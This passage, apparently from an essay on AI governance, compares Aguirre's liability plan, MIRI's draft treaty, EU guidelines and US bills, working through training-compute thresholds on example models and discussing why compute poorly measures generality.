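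Aguirre would also make companies strictly liable for harm caused by systems with all three strong properties, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Normally, a victim has to show that a company was at fault. Liability would also be "joint and several", meaning a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

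Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Under strict liability, that risk costs its developer $10 million on average. Under the ordinary rule, which requires victims to prove fault, the risk would cost $2 million if they could do so only a fifth of the time. A $5 million safeguard that removed the risk would then save the developer money only under strict liability.

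A developer could return to the ordinary rule by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe. Aguirre defines a narrow system here as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope" of tasks that its developers specifically designed and trained it to do. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's argument, but a developer claiming the exemption for small systems would need only credible estimates of compute. Cases that the wording left unclear would be decided against the developer, which gives developers a reason to build clearly narrow systems.

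Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns and no courts would remain after human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He wants it mainly because legislators could introduce it sooner than a full licensing system.

### Definitions of superintelligence

Other proposals define the most advanced AI by what it can do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive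 tasks, and refers favourably to "innovative AI tools".

The statement is a demand and not a draft law, so its wording can be loose. A bill needs more detail. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme before release. The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three features together:

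- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
- It matches or exceeds people across most domains.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control.

The first two features resemble Aguirre's three properties. But matching people across most domains is closer to what most writers call AGI than to the statement's description of superintelligence. A ban using the senators' definition would therefore stop development considerably earlier than one using the statement's.

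Nobody can apply definitions like these until the system exists, because someone would have to train the model to discover that it outperformed everyone. A ban on development has to take effect before then, so it needs a criterion that officials can check in advance. The senators' bill also uses compute for this purpose, and would send systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for testing.

California uses the same figure in an AI transparency law signed in September 2025. The law counts a model as a "frontier" model only if it was trained on broad data, is designed for general output, can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. As in the EU, the law describes generality in words and uses the number of operations to measure scale.

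### Applying the rules to one small model

The European guidelines include eight example models with their training compute. Model A, as PPC Land reports, has 3.8 billion weights and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A common formula estimates the compute of such a model:

6 × weights × tokens = 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Processing the token uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

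| Rules | Limits that matter | Result for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Presumed general-purpose above 10²³ | At 75% of the limit, so not presumed general-purpose |
| MIRI's draft | Reported above 10²², banned above 10²⁴ | Reported and monitored |
| Aguirre's plan | Prohibited above 10²⁷ | About 13,000 times below the cap, probably in RT-1 |

The EU result is only a starting point. The Commission could still decide that the model displays significant generality, because language models of this size can usually summarise, translate, answer questions and write simple programs. The model would have been well above the limit in the draft guidelines of April 2025.

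Under MIRI's draft, a company could train Model A in about eight weeks on 16 H100s, a cluster too small to require inspection, but it would still have to report the run. Under Aguirre's plan, the model is general but weak and passive, so generality is its only strong property. Its small size alone would also exempt it from strict liability under the plan.

That could change if Model A had been trained on a larger model's answers. Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to Model A's total. If the larger model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, Model A's total would be slightly higher than that, and it would lose the exemption for small systems, whose limit is a tenth of the cap or lower. It could still qualify for an exemption for weak systems.

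Model H, another of the guidelines' examples, has only 1 billion weights, but its training took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly nine times as much as Model A and well above the EU limit. The Commission estimated this figure from the hardware. The developers used H100 chips for 370,000 hours in total, and an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so the chips must have worked at roughly half their full speed:

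370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.49 ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Model H appears to be Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Michaud and colleagues pruned to predict Python. Meta says it trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, the formula used for Model A would give about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the limit. Much of the difference probably comes from running larger Llama models, whose predictions the small model was trained to imitate. Counting that computation can put a model above the limit. Under the guidelines, developers should count the computation used to generate training data and give estimates accurate to within 30%.

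### Why compute is a poor measure of generality

Model H is above the EU's limit and Model A is below it, but nothing suggests that Model H can do a wider range of tasks. Compute can't show how wide that range is, because the formula for it includes the size of the network and the amount of data, but not what the data is. A developer could use 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train a network on Go positions and get a program that only plays Go.

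Among language models, compute is more informative. A larger model trained on more text usually has more skills, so its compute gives some indication of its breadth as well as its quality. Compute can't be used this way to compare models trained on different kinds of data.

The three sets of rules would each treat Evo 2, the biological model, differently. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. The EU's presumption would not apply, because Evo 2 produces DNA sequences and not language. MIRI's ban would apply unless the council granted an exception. Aguirre's cap is more than 400 times Evo 2's training compute, so the model would go into one of his ordinary tiers, perhaps a higher one because it might contribute to a biological weapon.

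Even as a measure of capability, compute gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over six years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what now takes 10²⁷. A fixed limit would then allow ever more capable general models. The plan's restrictions on research are meant to slow these efficiency gains, and Aguirre's international agency could lower the caps.

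Models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer, and a limit on training doesn't restrict this. Aguirre's cap on running speed restricts some of it. MIRI's plan mostly doesn't, because, as Scher and colleagues explain, controls on running models would be more invasive. They acknowledge that their approach depends on progress continuing to require large amounts of training.

Supporters of compute limits know most of this. Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk. The notes to the website's treaty draft say that MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. By contrast, developers have to plan their compute in advance. Outsiders also have a reasonable chance of detecting large training runs, because these need thousands of scarce, expensive chips.

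### Whether a blurred line can be a legal limit

Generality comes in degrees, as critics of the distinction rightly say, but that alone doesn't make the distinction useless in law. Countries enforce speed limits even though driving at 51 kilometres per hour is barely different from driving at 50. The notes to the website's draft give the example of a 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 would have been hardly any different. An exact number leaves less room for argument about whether someone broke the agreement.

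A speed limit works because speed is closely related to the harm that cars do. A limit on compute is more like a law against large engines. Inspectors could enforce that law easily, and it might prevent some accidents, but it would ban careful lorry drivers and allow a reckless driver in a small car. Generality is vague, but the bigger problem is that nothing easy to measure closely tracks it.

Lawmakers can deal with this by combining a number with a judgement. Traffic law, for example, has both a speed limit and an offence of dangerous driving. Similarly, in the EU's definition, the number creates a presumption and the final decision depends on what the model can do. This approach covers small general models and excludes large narrow ones, but it leaves developers near the line uncertain, as the makers of Model A would be. That uncertainty is tolerable when the result is some extra paperwork,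 but much less so when it is a ban or a criminal charge. Aguirre's preference for crisp prohibitions and looser management follows the same reasoning.

Exact limits also encourage people to design around them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited most warships smaller than battleships to 10,000 tons, and the countries that signed it built a generation of cruisers at almost exactly that weight. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded certain speed limits, including one for the connections between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. By the time the United States tightened the rule a year later, many of these chips were already in China.

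An AI developer could respond to a compute limit by stopping just below it, copying a larger model's abilities into a smaller one, or calling a general product narrow. The EU's law and the proposals cover some of these workarounds. Aguirre's proposal addresses copying by counting the larger model's compute. In MIRI's draft, the head of the agency could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require the council's agreement. The EU's definition applies however a company markets its model, so selling a chatbot as a transcription service wouldn't exempt it.

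How strict a limit should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a certain type of model is dangerous. If *D* is the cost of permitting a dangerous model and *B* is the benefit lost by forbidding a safe one, forbidding is better when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If permitting a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as forbidding a safe one, a ban makes sense whenever *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to be above 50%.

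Scher and colleagues reason this way when they choose a low limit, because they think too high a limit could lead to extinction. They also list their plan's downsides, including useful AI that nobody would build, losses to industry and some risk that governments would abuse the new powers. Aguirre adds that a government can lift a ban later but may be unable to undo the release of a superintelligent system. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that ordinary safeguards can contain advanced AI would put *p* much lower, and the same calculation would then favour a high limit or none. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, because nobody has measured *p*.

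A compute limit wrongly forbids large narrow systems, such as a weather model that needs an unusual amount of training, but their developers will complain and a council can grant an exception. It also wrongly permits small general systems that are more capable than anyone expected. Their developers have no reason to ask for a review, so officials will find these systems only if they also look below the limit, as MIRI's draft would have them do.
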